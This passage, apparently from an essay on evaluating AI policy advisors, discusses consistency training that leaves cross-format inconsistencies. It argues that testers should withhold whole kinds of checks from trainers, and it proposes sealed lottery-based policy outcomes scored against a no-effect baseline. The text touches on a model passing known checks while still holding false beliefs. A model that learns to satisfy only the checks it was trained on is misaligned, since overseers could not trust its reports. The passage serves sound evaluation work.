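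Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the penalty and the calibration score nearly eliminated contradictions between a statement and its negation, but larger inconsistencies remained between question formats. When Dragonevskiy asked the same questions in Russian with yes-or-no answers and in English with true-or-false answers, the average profit fell only from 0.116 to 0.041. A tester who checked only negations would have missed the remaining inconsistency.

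A council's tester should therefore hold back whole kinds of checks as well as individual questions. If the trainer used negation and paraphrase, the tester could use the three-part identity, new policies and a different answer format. Training and testing should both put related questions in separate sessions, but this doesn't make the answers independent evidence. The same model produces all of them, so a false claim it learned in training will appear in every session.

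To expose a mistaken belief that policies have no effect, the tester needs outcomes that the advisor hasn't seen. A national government could assign policies to cities by lottery and keep the results sealed until advisors have predicted the effects. Because some policies do have little effect, the test should include several policies and compare each advisor with one that always predicts zero. Suppose three policies change the share of cities meeting a target by 30, 0 and −10 percentage points. The no-effect advisor has an average squared error of (900 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 333. An advisor that predicts 20, 5 and 0 has an error of (100 + 25 + 100)/3 = 75, even though all three of its predictions are wrong. If an advisor can't beat the no-effect advisor, the test provides no evidence that it knows what policies do, however consistent its answers are.
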